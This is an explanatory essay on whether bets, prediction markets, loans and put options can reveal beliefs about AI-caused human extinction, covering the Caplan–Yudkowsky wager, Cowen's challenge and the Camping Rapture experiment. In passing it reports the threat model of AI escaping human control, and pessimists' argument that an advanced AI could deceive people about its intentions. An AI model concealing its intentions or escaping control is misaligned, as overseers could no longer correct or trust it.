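# Betting on human extinction from AI: what wagers and markets can and cannot reveal about the risk

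## What it means to bet on human extinction

A bet on human extinction is an agreement to exchange money depending on whether any humans are still alive on a stated date. A few people have made such bets, and others have argued about whether the bets make sense. The argument is now mostly about extinction caused by advanced artificial intelligence, which some researchers expect to escape human control and kill everyone. People who propose the bets hope to learn how likely that is, or at least how likely the bettors really think it is.

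A bet normally pays the person who was right, but someone who correctly bet on human extinction would be dead. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist each stake $100 on whether humanity survives until 2040, and agree to settle up then. The pessimist pays $100 if humanity survives but gains nothing if it doesn't, because nobody is left to hand over the money or spend it. Better odds don't help, because the pessimist couldn't spend a larger prize either. So someone who is nearly certain of extinction has as much reason to refuse the pessimist's side as someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand. Robin Hanson, an economist known for his work on betting markets, raised the same problem for markets generally in *Refuge Markets*.

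### How odds express a probability

Betting odds are easier to explain with a question that people will live to see answered, such as whether a candidate will win an election. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if she wins and nothing if she loses trades at 20 cents. A buyer risks 20 cents to gain 80, which gamblers call odds of 4 to 1. Someone who puts her chances at 20% would expect to break even on average, because a hundred such contracts cost $20 and about twenty of them would pay $1 each. This is why people read a price of 20 cents as a probability of 20%. More generally, if one side stakes *a* against the other side's *b*, the implied probability of the first side winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*), here 20/(20 + 80).

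A market in such contracts is a prediction market, and economists tend to trust its prices more than they trust most individual forecasters, because people who know something the others don't can profit by trading on it. If a contract costs 20 cents, a trader who thinks the candidate's real chance is 30% will buy, since the contract should be worth 30 cents, and a trader who thinks the chance is 10% will sell. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so informed traders move the price towards what they know. Traders who are wrong lose money and eventually have less of it to trade with.

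There is evidence that this works for ordinary events. *Prediction Markets*, a standard survey by Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), concluded that market forecasts are typically fairly accurate and beat most moderately sophisticated alternatives. One of its examples is a contract on whether an official would resign by the end of August 2003. Early trading implied a 40% chance, and the price then moved as news came in.

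Giberson's *Justin Wolfers Writing on Prediction Markets and the Presidential Campaign* quotes a newspaper column in which Wolfers later illustrated the same idea more simply. You could buy a $1 bill for 44 cents, but you would get the bill only if Hillary Clinton became the next president. An extinction contract would pay only after the buyer's death. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out before 2040 is therefore worth nothing to whoever holds it at the end, whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 90%. A buyer might hope to resell it to someone more worried, but the last holder still gets nothing. An extinction market lacks both of the forces that discipline an election market, because well-informed pessimists can't collect and mistaken optimists never suffer a loss that matters to them. A price near zero would therefore not be evidence that the risk is near zero.

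### Paying the pessimist first

The usual solution to this problem is a prepaid bet, in which the optimist pays the pessimist now and the pessimist repays a larger sum later if humanity still exists. For example, the optimist might pay $100 now, and the pessimist might owe $200 on 1 January 2040, adjusted for consumer price inflation.

If people are alive on that date, the pessimist, who has had the use of the optimist's $100 in the meantime, repays it plus another $100, both in today's money. If humanity dies out first, the pessimist has had $100 to spend during the remaining years and never repays anything. The optimist's only loss is going without the $100 over those years, because the unpaid $200 would have been no use to anybody.

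So each side can expect to come out ahead by its own estimate, as any bet requires. The economist Bryan Caplan, who has made more than one such bet, describes the pessimist's share in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) as "extra spending money during the Last Days". The pessimist has to spend the money to benefit from it, since one who dies with the $100 still in a savings account has gained nothing by being right.

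A prepaid bet has the same cash flows as a loan that is cancelled if humanity goes extinct. The return therefore depends on how long the optimist waits for repayment, and doubling your money in four years is a far better return than doubling it in thirteen. Caplan agreed to pay the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in 2017 against $200 in 2030. He wrote in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he was mainly betting that real interest rates (the yearly return on lending after inflation) would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his money without the bet. Like any lender, the optimist also risks default, in which everyone survives but the pessimist doesn't pay.

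Hanson's own solution changes the prize rather than the timing. *Refuge Markets* proposes trade in tickets that would give the holder a place in a shelter for a set period, perhaps in an old mine with years of food and power. A ticket is most valuable just before a disaster, while its owner is still alive, so its price should rise when traders think a disaster is coming. But the price would reflect only disasters in which a shelter improves the holder's chances. Traders would have no reason to buy a ticket if they expected a catastrophe to kill the people in the mine as well, which is the kind of catastrophe the strongest pessimists about AI have in mind.

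### Private wagers, exchanges and play money

The information in a set of odds also depends on who is betting and what they are betting with. A private wager is an agreement between particular people on terms they write themselves. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records one that five people made on the social network X in August 2026. Three of them, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 in total on US real GDP per person growing by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against it. These odds of 4 to 1 imply a probability of 20%, as with the election contract.

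But neither side of that bet has to believe that the chance is 20%. If both are betting only to make money, MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower. The odds fall between the two estimates but don't show how far either is from 20%. This bet is also much easier to interpret than one on extinction, because the winner can spend the money whichever way it turns out.

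On a real-money exchange, strangers trade standard contracts at a public price. The best-known academic example is the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade contracts on American elections. With many traders, the price can combine a lot of scattered information, which two people agreeing on terms over social media can't do. An exchange usually collects the stakes before the event and pays the winners out of them, so losers can't refuse to pay. But this safeguard defeats the purpose of a prepaid extinction bet, because if the exchange holds the pessimist's $200 until 2040, the pessimist can't spend it before then.

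Play-money markets such as Manifold work in a similar way, except that people trade in points or a site's own currency. Almost anyone can take part for little or no money, and users can open questions that a commercial exchange might never list, including ones about extinction. Traders may care a good deal about their standing on the site, but they lose little or no money on a bad forecast. A play-money price of 5% is therefore a different kind of evidence from a friend's willingness to bet $10,000 at odds of 19 to 1, even though both convert to the same probability.

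### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction means the death of all human beings. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the people most pessimistic about AI, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he means extinction literally, as "the last human drawing the last breath".

An existential catastrophe is any event that destroys humanity's long-term prospects, a broader category than extinction. It also includes a permanent loss of control, after which people go on living, possibly in large numbers, with no say in what becomes of the world. In casual discussion, people use "p(doom)" for both, as shorthand for someone's probability that AI ends in disaster. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others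 include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, illustrates why this matters. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies build it without better alignment (methods for making an AI system pursue what its developers intend), and he adds that most people could then die. This is a conditional forecast of existential catastrophe, not of extinction, so a person who held it could consistently turn down the pessimist's side of an extinction bet. Under the terms that Caplan published in 2017, the optimist wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth, whoever or whatever is in charge.

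Human extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than existential catastrophe as a whole. Someone who gives 10% for existential catastrophe might give 8% for extinction, or 1%. Even a bet that perfectly revealed the probability of extinction would give only a minimum for the probability of existential catastrophe.

### Why people want a better measure

Published estimates of the risk vary widely. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (September 2026) reported Evan Hubinger's estimate that there is a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Hubinger leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic.

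The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports lower estimates than Hubinger's. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. For such an event by 2030, the median expert gave 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Extinction caused by AI would count as such a catastrophe, so a consistent expert's figure for extinction can be no higher. The estimates differ partly because Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. But even for the whole period to 2050, assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave this far less deadly event a 5% chance, half of Hubinger's minimum for extinction.

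Larger surveys haven't narrowed the range of estimates much. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026); a year earlier the median had been 5%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%, and asks what a non-expert should do with that. Well-known individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Yann LeCun at under 0.01% and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, although not everyone on such lists means the same thing by doom.

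Language models agree on the risk more closely than human researchers do, but their agreement probably doesn't help in estimating it. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10.0%, with nine in ten models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 human researchers who had answered the same question in 2023, nine in ten fell between 0% and 70%. Kauk suggests that the models likely reproduce what is in their training data, including published polls, so their agreement would reflect human guesses rather than provide a check on them.

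Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that nobody has measured the risk of extinction from AI. The odds of dying in a plane crash are based on a century of records, but there are no such records for AI extinction. Shendruk adds that averaging many baseless estimates only produces another baseless estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, partly agrees. He gave a figure of 10% to 20% on CNN in August 2026 but, as Scribner reports, called anyone's estimate of this sort "a wild guess".

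Betting wouldn't supply the missing records either, but it might make people more careful with their estimates. A survey respondent who writes down 10% when 1% would be closer to the truth loses no money by it. Neither does an AI lab employee who says 10%, which Axios suggests may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. With money at stake, both would have a reason to think harder.

People disagree about what a bet can reveal when the event would kill the bettors. Caplan and his supporters argue that it still reveals beliefs. In their view, a sincere pessimist should be glad to take money now and repay it in a future that probably won't come, so a refusal suggests that the stated fear is exaggerated. Others reply that the odds cannot be read as a probability, because the odds also depend on interest rates, trust between the two sides, and what money is worth to people who expect to die soon.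 Some object to the bets themselves, because they think it is wrong to seek a profit from mass death or that a large enough stake could give someone a reason to hasten it.

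## The view that betting shows what people believe

People who defend betting on public questions complain that commentators rarely lose anything when they are wrong. A bet would help readers tell whether a columnist who predicts a disaster believes it or just likes the sound of it. Caplan wrote on the economics website Econlib (2016) that he grew up thinking only fools bet, until Hanson led him to conclude that intellectuals who refuse to bet on their beliefs are "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards".

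Caplan put it more calmly on Econlib (2013), where he defended Hanson and another economist, Alex Tabarrok. He said they were claiming only that bets are a very good way to discover what people really think and to work out who is right. These are separate purposes, and a bet on extinction could serve one without the other. Caplan also denied wanting to see losers humiliated. His "Bettor's Oath" includes a promise not to shame an opponent who loses, because he thinks a losing bettor has more honour than people who only talk.

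Caplan is at least as worried about exaggeration as about lying. On Econlib (2015) he imagined a supporter of the minimum wage who claimed only a 70% chance that the gains in wages outweigh the lost jobs. He argued that real campaigners don't talk like that, because careful statements of probability don't excite the public. He proposed a "Betting Norm" under which people would laugh at any public figure who refused to bet large sums on their claims, taken literally. Someone who said that AI will kill everyone would then have to accept a bet at long odds or admit that they meant something weaker.

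The best-known slogan for this view is the title of Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). The post defended the forecaster Nate Silver, whose model made Barack Obama a strong favourite for re-election that year. Silver had offered one of his critics a bet, and the public editor of the *New York Times*, which published his blog, had objected that this was inappropriate for a Times journalist. In a passage that appears in Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*, Tabarrok argued that the newspaper should make such bets compulsory. It would bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied, pick his side at random, and tell him which side only after the election. Silver would then have no financial reason to want either candidate to win, but Tabarrok thought he would care a great deal about the accuracy of his forecast.

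Tabarrok argued in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* that betting acts like a tax on nonsense, and a tax usually reduces the supply of whatever is taxed. People who talk nonsense are more likely to lose their bets, he argued, and the prospect of betting makes people think more carefully before they speak. An extinction bet might have this effect even if nobody signs it, because a pessimist who considers owing $200 in 2040 has to ask herself whether she really expects to be dead by then.

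The advocates haven't always agreed with one another. Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* quotes an earlier worry of Tyler Cowen, the economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan replied that it would tax only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. A reader of Caplan's 2016 post objected more simply that someone can be confident and still refuse to bet because she dislikes risk.

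A smaller stake partly solves that problem, since a person who would never risk $10,000 may risk $100. But people can also afford to lose $100 for fun or publicity, so a small bet is weaker evidence that they mean what they say. Yudkowsky, who took $100 from Caplan in 2017, said in the comments below Caplan (2017) that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the odds. And most people won't bet at all. When someone asked on Twitter why supporters of betting don't bet more, Caplan answered that getting people who are wrong to bet "is like pulling teeth" (Econlib, 2013).

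### Cowen's challenge to buy puts

In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen suggests that AI pessimists bet against the stock market by spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money put options and keeping the rest of their money in ordinary investments. A put is the right to sell something at a fixed price until a set date. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and a put lets its owner sell at 70. The put is cheap because it will be worthless unless the index falls below 70, but if the index crashes to 40, the put is worth 30. Cowen says that few, if any, pessimists are buying such puts, and he suspects that deep down they don't expect AI to turn out so badly.

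Cowen was answering the science writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously, so that a bet against the market would probably lose him money. Chivers also sees some chance that AI kills everyone, but the bet would be useless to him then. Cowen replied that most of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm before everyone dies, when someone who had bet against the market by buying put options could sell them at a profit. He had made the same argument in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), where he suggested that pessimists could use the profits to relieve suffering in Somalia in the few years left.

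Some pessimists told Cowen at a conference that extinction would come as a complete surprise, because an advanced AI would be able to deceive people about its intentions. He answered that this meant predicting that their arguments would never persuade another investor, since otherwise prices would fall at least partly in advance. A critic could reasonably object that this doesn't follow. An investor could become convinced that extinction will come suddenly and still see no point in buying a put that would never pay him. Many investors could therefore accept the argument without prices falling.

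Cowen's challenge works better against people who expect AI to do serious, visible damage before it causes extinction. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* reports that the share price of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, has more than doubled in six months, partly because of concern about AI-enabled hacking. The column adds that a worried investor willing to take more risk could buy credit-default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, on the debt of regional banks that hackers might target. But it concludes that nobody can hedge against extinction itself.

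According to the blog Strange Loop Canon, pessimists usually give Cowen one of two answers. Some say they acted on their beliefs by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and got rich. Others say that markets can't price an event that nobody can foresee. Cowen replies that if markets price such risks badly, pessimists have more reason to buy puts, presumably because the puts would be too cheap. His reply is reasonable for a crash that people survive, since they could then collect on the puts.

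In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) reports that people who worry about AI safety mostly recommend buying, the opposite of Cowen's trade. He says they told him to buy Nvidia, and that some recommend out-of-the-money call options on index funds, which pay if the market rises steeply. They think AI will transform the economy and might then kill everyone. Yglesias argues that an investor would act mainly on the expected transformation, whether the chance of extinction is 5% or 85%. He does find it a little embarrassing for them that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

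Cowen gives people who fear extinction from AI no credit for buying shares such as Nvidia's, because shares can earn a normal return even for someone who bought them for the wrong reasons. He is right that owning Nvidia is poor evidence that a person fears extinction. But someone who expects a boom followed by a sudden end may fear extinction and still not own puts, so the lack of puts is poor evidence that she doesn't fear it.

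On Econlib, Caplan gives his own reason to doubt Cowen's test. Someone who forecasts that unemployment will fall to 4% needn't buy shares, he argues, because share prices may already reflect the expected fall, but it would make no sense for them to refuse a bet on unemployment itself. By this reasoning, turning down a prepaid bet on extinction reveals more about a pessimist's beliefs than never buying a put option.

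### Caplan's argument that pessimists should borrow

When Caplan announced his bet with Yudkowsky, the economist Scott Sumner pointed out in the comments that nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Caplan has since used this point against the pessimists. In his 2026 post, he says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy the final years, and that doomers obviously would borrow if they took their own view seriously. This test applies to anyone who can get a bank loan, even if they have nobody to bet against.

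The same argument applies to savings. Someone who expects to be dead by 2035 has no use for a pension that starts in 2050, so she should stop paying into it and spend the money now. If someone says she expects this but keeps saving as before, Caplan's reasoning suggests that she doesn't believe it.

Some people who were sure of a date have behaved much as Caplan predicts. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster, announced that God would take the saved up to heaven in the Rapture on 21 May 2011. He said everyone else would suffer on Earth until God destroyed it on 21 October. Neither group would have any use for money after 21 May. Journalists reported that some of Camping's followers were running down their bank accounts or closing their businesses. But people can make a show of faith to impress their friends, and reporters look for the most striking cases.

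### The experiment with Camping's followers

Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, tested how sincere the followers were by offering them money. They set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on 8 and 15 May. For comparison, they recruited members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect a Judgment Day but believe nobody can know the date.

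Each participant chose privately between $5 that day and a larger amount in four weeks, by which time 21 May would have passed. The researchers showed them 50 amounts, from $1 to $500, and asked them to circle every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 now. The smallest amount each person circled was their cutoff. The researchers then tossed one or more coins to decide whether the choice would count, and if it did, they drew one of the 50 amounts at random. Participants whose cutoff was above that amount got a $5 cheque immediately. The others got a cheque for the amount drawn, which they couldn't cash for four weeks.

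This method, which economists call a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, gives people no reason to exaggerate, because the draw sets the size of the offer and their cutoff determines only whether they accept it. If a woman would wait for $20 but circles only amounts of $100 or more, she gains nothing by it, and she misses an offer she would have wanted if the researchers draw $60.

Of the 23 followers in the final sample, 22 had a cutoff of $500, the top of the scale, and the other had a cutoff of $200. The median cutoff among the 29 Adventists was $7, so a typical Adventist would wait four weeks for an extra $2.

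The researchers converted these cutoffs into beliefs with a short formula:

$5 = *δ* × *p* × *V*

Here *V* is the cutoff, *p* is the probability that the person gives to life going on as usual, and *δ* is what a dollar in four weeks is worth today to someone who is sure of being able to use it. The researchers took *δ* from the median Adventist, for whom $7 later was worth $5 now, so *δ* is 5/7, or about 0.71. For a follower with a cutoff of $500, *p* is 5/(0.71 × 500), or 1.4%. The typical follower was therefore 98.6% sure of the Rapture, or possibly more, because the scale stopped at $500. The same formula gives 96.5% for the follower who would have accepted $200.

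Cowen, who learned of the study from Hanson, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* that such groups seem to "really mean it", at least in an experiment. The study is the best evidence that choices about money can show what people think, even about the end of the world.

The experiment is also good evidence that such choices can measure how strongly people believe something without showing whether they are right. The followers' choices implied a 98.6% chance of the Rapture, but 21 May passed without it. On an online message board, followers proposed one new date after another until Camping announced on 23 May that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place.

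The researchers also gave some participants a 6% chance that their choice would count and others a 50% chance, and found no significant difference between the two groups' cutoffs. If a stake works like Tabarrok's tax, the followers with more to lose should have been readier to accept later payment. But the stakes were small. If the choice counted, someone willing to wait for any amount above $5 could expect about $79, or $74 more than a follower who insisted on $5 now. Pretending to believe in the Rapture therefore cost about $37 on average in the 50% group and less than $5 in the 6% group.

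Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test whether believers would also have turned down $5,000 or $5 million, because ethics rules barred such large sums. Their sample was small, and about half of their recruits declined to take part after reading the consent form. Some others stayed away because the study seemed too much like gambling, or like work on the Sabbath. The researchers think those people were probably stricter Christians than the ones who took part, so they may have believed at least as firmly.

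The 98.6% figure also assumes that Camping's followers were as patient as the Adventists in the comparison group and trusted the researchers just as much to pay. Followers may also have thought that God would save only those with complete faith, as the researchers assume in their model. A follower who thought this might have refused $500 because accepting it felt like admitting doubt, and the formula would count that refusal as near-certainty.

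### Weaker fears without a date

Most people who worry about AI are less certain than Camping's followers and don't name a day. In this they are more like the Adventists, who on average gave about a 40% chance that Judgment Day would come within their lifetimes. The Adventists' choices about money looked normal, which was consistent with that belief. If 40% is spread evenly over 40 years, the chance for any four weeks is about 0.1%, which should raise a $7 cutoff by less than a cent. So the experiment could detect a firm belief about 21 May but not a sincere 40% belief about the coming decades.

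Borrowing lasts longer than four weeks, so a moderate fear should affect it more. Suppose a woman will earn $500,000 over the next ten years and $500,000 over the ten years after that. She can save or borrow at a real interest rate of 5%, which means that each dollar she borrows now costs her $1.63 ten years later. If AI causes extinction, it does so just as the first ten years end. Suppose also that each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her welfare, a common assumption in economics. Her best plan then depends on how likely she thinks extinction is:

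| Her probability of extinction | What she should do in the first ten years |
|---|---|
| 0% | Save about $97,000 |
| 20% | Save about $52,000 |
| 50% | Borrow about $38,000 |
| 90% | Borrow about $234,000 |

She does something like what Caplan describes only if she puts the chance of extinction at 90%. At 20% she should still save, because there is an 80% chance she'll be alive and need the money. At 50% she should borrow, but less than a tenth of what she earns over those ten years. Different assumptions would change the amounts, but she would still have a reason not to borrow massively, because the more she borrows, the less each extra dollar adds to her life now and the poorer she'll be if she survives.

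Some people make the same point using the example of nuclear war. Many who feared it during the Cold War still kept their savings, and it would be odd to call them all hypocrites. On the figures above, a person who gave nuclear war a 20% chance of killing everyone should have saved less than she otherwise would have, but she shouldn't have emptied her account. An observer who sees only her bank balance can't tell how much she would have saved without the fear.

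Even a very pessimistic person may be unable to borrow as much as Caplan has in mind. Banks lend against income and property, and they charge more for a loan with no security. At a real interest rate of 12%, each dollar borrowed costs $3.11 to repay after ten years. If a dollar were worth as much to her then as now, she would need to put the chance of extinction by then at 68% or more for the loan to make sense. At 5% interest, she would need to put it at only 39%. She might also feel dishonest taking a loan she doesn't expect to repay, even if she thinks the lender will be dead.

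Many of the people most worried about AI would rather spend money on preventing extinction than on enjoying themselves beforehand. This explains why they aren't taking expensive holidays, but it only partly answers Caplan, because someone who thinks there are five years left to prevent a catastrophe has a strong reason to borrow now to fund research or campaigning while it could still help. But she may be wrong about the date, and a campaigner who went bankrupt in 2031 would have nothing left to spend if the danger remained in 2035.

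Caplan's argument is therefore strongest against people who claim to be nearly certain that extinction will come soon. If someone says that extinction within ten years is 90% likely, but pays the maximum into her pension and hasn't increased her spending or her donations, it is reasonable to ask whether she believes her own estimate.

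## The view that the odds cannot be read as a probability

Many critics of extinction bets accept that betting can reveal what people think about elections or unemployment. But they object that the terms on which someone will bet about extinction depend on more than how likely she thinks it is. Other factors also matter, such as what she pays to borrow and whether the other side trusts her. An outsider who sees only the terms can't separate these factors from her beliefs.

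### What a price measures

A contract that pays $1 in some future situation is worth more to a buyer if the situation is likely, and also if she would badly need the money there. Economists who study asset prices combine the two in a formula. Leaving interest aside, it is:

price = *p* × *m*

Here *p* is the probability of the situation, and *m* is the marginal value of money in it, or how much an extra dollar would be worth to her then compared with a dollar today. For most people a dollar is worth about the same whoever wins an election, so *m* is close to 1 and the price is close to the probability. But suppose a family has a 1% chance of losing its house to fire, and a dollar would be worth twice as much to it afterward. The family would pay up to 2 cents for each dollar of fire insurance, and anyone who read that price as a probability would think fires were twice as common as they are.

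For extinction, *m* is zero, because nobody would be alive to use the money. The price is then zero whatever the probability *p* is, and *p* can't be recovered by dividing the price by *m*, because zero divided by zero is undefined. A real contract might still trade at a cent or two, perhaps because its holders hope to resell it or because loose wording might let it pay out while some people are alive. That price would reflect the resale hopes or the wording, and would be consistent with almost any risk of extinction.

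Decision theorists knew about this problem long before anyone bet on AI. They call it state-dependent utility, because how much use a person has for money depends on the state of the world. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) imagines a visitor who consults an expert to find out who will win an election. The expert expects a certain candidate to win, but thinks his victory would be so disastrous that she would no longer care about money. She therefore won't bet on him, and the visitor would conclude from her bets that he was going to lose.

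The economist Robert Aumann sketched the best-known example in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants his expert opinion and asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets. Smith thinks she has a 50% chance of survival. If she lives, he will value money in proportion to the amount. If she dies, he will become more cautious, and a prize of *x* dollars will be worth only √*x* to him.

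Suppose the theorist offers him a choice between two bets. One pays if his wife dies. The other pays if she lives and he also wins a small lottery, a combination with a 10% chance. With a prize of $100, the first bet is worth 0.5 × √100, or 5, and the second is worth 0.1 × 100, or 10. He picks the second, as if his wife's death were less than 10% likely. With a prize of $9, the bets are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he picks the first, as if her death were more than 10% likely. His belief is the same in both cases, but changing the prize reverses what his choice seems to show about it.

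Savage, the recipient of Aumann's letter, had devised a standard way to infer a person's probabilities from her choices. His method assigns an event zero probability if she doesn't care which prize she would get in that event. Under this method, someone who was 90% sure of extinction, and had no use for money after it, would therefore be counted as certain that humanity will survive.

Baccelli argues that a complete solution must draw on preferences people have but can't act on, as well as on their choices. With extinction, an observer would have to ask a pessimist how much she would value money in various imagined futures, and believe her answers. Advocates of betting wanted to avoid relying on such testimony.

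### The break-even probability of a prepaid bet

A prepaid bet pays the pessimist while everyone is alive, so the value of her payout isn't multiplied by zero. But the two payments are years apart, so the terms also depend on how much people value having money sooner.

Suppose the optimist pays $1 now, and the pessimist owes *k* dollars after *T* years if humanity survives. If she puts the chance of extinction at *p*, she expects to repay (1 − *p*) × *k* on average. She would also rather owe a dollar later than a dollar today. Let *r* be the real interest rate at which she would be equally happy with money now or money later if she were sure of being alive. A dollar due in *T* years then counts as 1/(1 + *r*)^*T* of a dollar today, and she breaks even when

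1 = (1 − *p*) × *k* / (1 + *r*)^*T*

Rearranging this gives the break-even probability:

*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T* / *k*

If she is completely patient, so that *r* is zero, a bet that pays back double has a break-even probability of 50%. This is the figure most people would guess, since she stands to gain $1 or lose $1. But hardly anyone is so patient over many years. The table gives the break-even probability for a repayment of double at other rates:

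| Her real interest rate | Repayment after 13 years | Repayment after 3 years and 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | Below zero | 29% |
| 20% | Below zero | 2% |

Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky was for thirteen years, and over that period the break-even probability falls to zero at an interest rate of about 5.5%, the rate Caplan mentioned when he announced the bet. Above that rate, the formula gives a negative number, so the bettor who is paid up front should take the money even if she is certain of survival, as anyone would take a cheap loan. Caplan's second bet, made in 2026, had the same multiple but a wait of less than four years. At the same interest rate, a promise to pay back double implies a much higher break-even probability over four years than over thirteen.

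Even when a bettor's interest rate is known, a single bet gives only a bound on the probability she assigns to extinction. If a woman whose rate is 2% accepts the thirteen-year bet, her acceptance can show only that she puts the probability at 35% or more, which could mean 36% or 99%. Outsiders also rarely know her rate. If it is 6%, because she has debts or wants the money soon, her acceptance is no evidence that she fears extinction.

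Refusals are ambiguous too. Suppose a woman honestly believes there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone within thirteen years. If her discount rate is below about 3.7%, she should turn this bet down because she is too likely to have to repay. Her refusal therefore wouldn't suggest that she exaggerates her fears, although a refusal from someone who claimed a 90% chance might.

### Why critics call the bet a loan

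In a comment below Caplan's 2017 announcement, Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan. The blog post *Loans are bets on doom* works through the cash flows. Someone who takes $100 today and returns $200 in ten years has borrowed at 7.18% a year, with all the interest due at the end. Some banks already offer loans, usually secured on land, that the borrower repays with one large payment at the end.

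If both sides of Caplan's thirteen-year bet could borrow or lend elsewhere at a real rate of 4%, the chance of extinction would not affect either side's decision. For each dollar she took, the pessimist would owe the optimist $2 at the end, but she would owe a bank only $1.67. She would escape either debt if humanity died out, so the bank loan is better for her whether she thinks extinction is 1% or 99% likely. The optimist could earn $1.67 by lending to somebody else, but he would lose that money in an extinction too. For money he was going to save anyway, the bet is therefore better at any probability.

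It matters again if the pessimist can't borrow any more at the bank's rate. Her own *r* is then higher or lower than the market's, and the break-even formula applies to her with that *r*. But to use the formula, an observer has to know what loans were available to her, which the terms of the bet don't show.

Caplan wrote that he would happily have bet at the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect his winnings whatever caused it. His side of the bet therefore doesn't distinguish a fear of AI from a fear of pandemics or nuclear war. The bet also can't distinguish a fear of extinction from a hope of great wealth. *Loans are bets on doom* groups extinction with a future so rich that nobody needs money, because repayment wouldn't matter to the borrower in either. A milder boom would also make repayment matter less. Suppose a borrower expects AI to double her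 spending within thirteen years, and each doubling adds the same amount to her welfare. A dollar will then be worth half as much to her as it is now, so she should be willing to pay back double even if she is sure that humanity will survive.

Sumner suggested that the bet's purpose might be to put two prominent intellectuals on record with predictions in a way that people would notice, and he thought that was fine. Without the public debate, he thought, the bet was really just a loan. On this view, the bet is useful mainly as a dated public statement, and readers should pay more attention to what the two men said about extinction than to the multiple they agreed on.

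### Default and the problem of collateral

Like any loan, a prepaid bet can go unpaid. Let *d* be the chance that the pessimist doesn't pay although humanity has survived. The optimist then receives his money only if people survive and she pays, so he breaks even when

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) = (1 + *r*)^*T* / *k*

The terms an optimist will accept depend on the probability that humanity survives multiplied by the probability that the pessimist then repays him. Suppose an optimist whose rate is 2% won't wait thirteen years for less than double his money. This implies that he thinks he has about a 65% chance of being repaid. He might think extinction is 35% likely and trust the pessimist completely. Or he might think extinction is impossible and that she is 35% likely to default. A 20% chance of extinction with a 19% chance of default would also fit.

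Default could easily be the larger of the two. The economist Garett Jones proposed a prepaid scheme on Econlib (2012) that he called an "uninsurance policy", because the seller collects premiums now and pays out only if things go well. He thought a promise of $2 for each $1 should be plenty for a twelve-year contract if the pessimist selling it had collateral (property that the optimist can take if she doesn't pay), but that she might have to promise $4 without it. He told would-be sellers that their "barrier to riches" was their own trustworthiness, not the apocalypse. Suppose $2 is an ordinary return for someone who has no fear of extinction. An observer who saw a $4 contract and ignored default would use the break-even formula to calculate a 50% chance of extinction, even though the whole difference came from a lack of trust.

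Ted Sanders, a reader of Caplan's 2017 post, counted three bets in that agreement: that both men or their estates would remember it and bother to settle, that real interest rates would stay low, and that the world wouldn't end. He thought the first had the most effect on the bet's value. Another reader suspected that Yudkowsky's credit risk was connected to his views on AI. This is plausible for pessimists in general, since people who don't expect a future have less reason to save for it. An optimist should then worry most about default by the most sincere pessimists, and ask them for the highest multiples. Some people would also accept a high multiple for reasons unrelated to extinction. An elderly man with no heirs, for example, might expect to die before the debt falls due.

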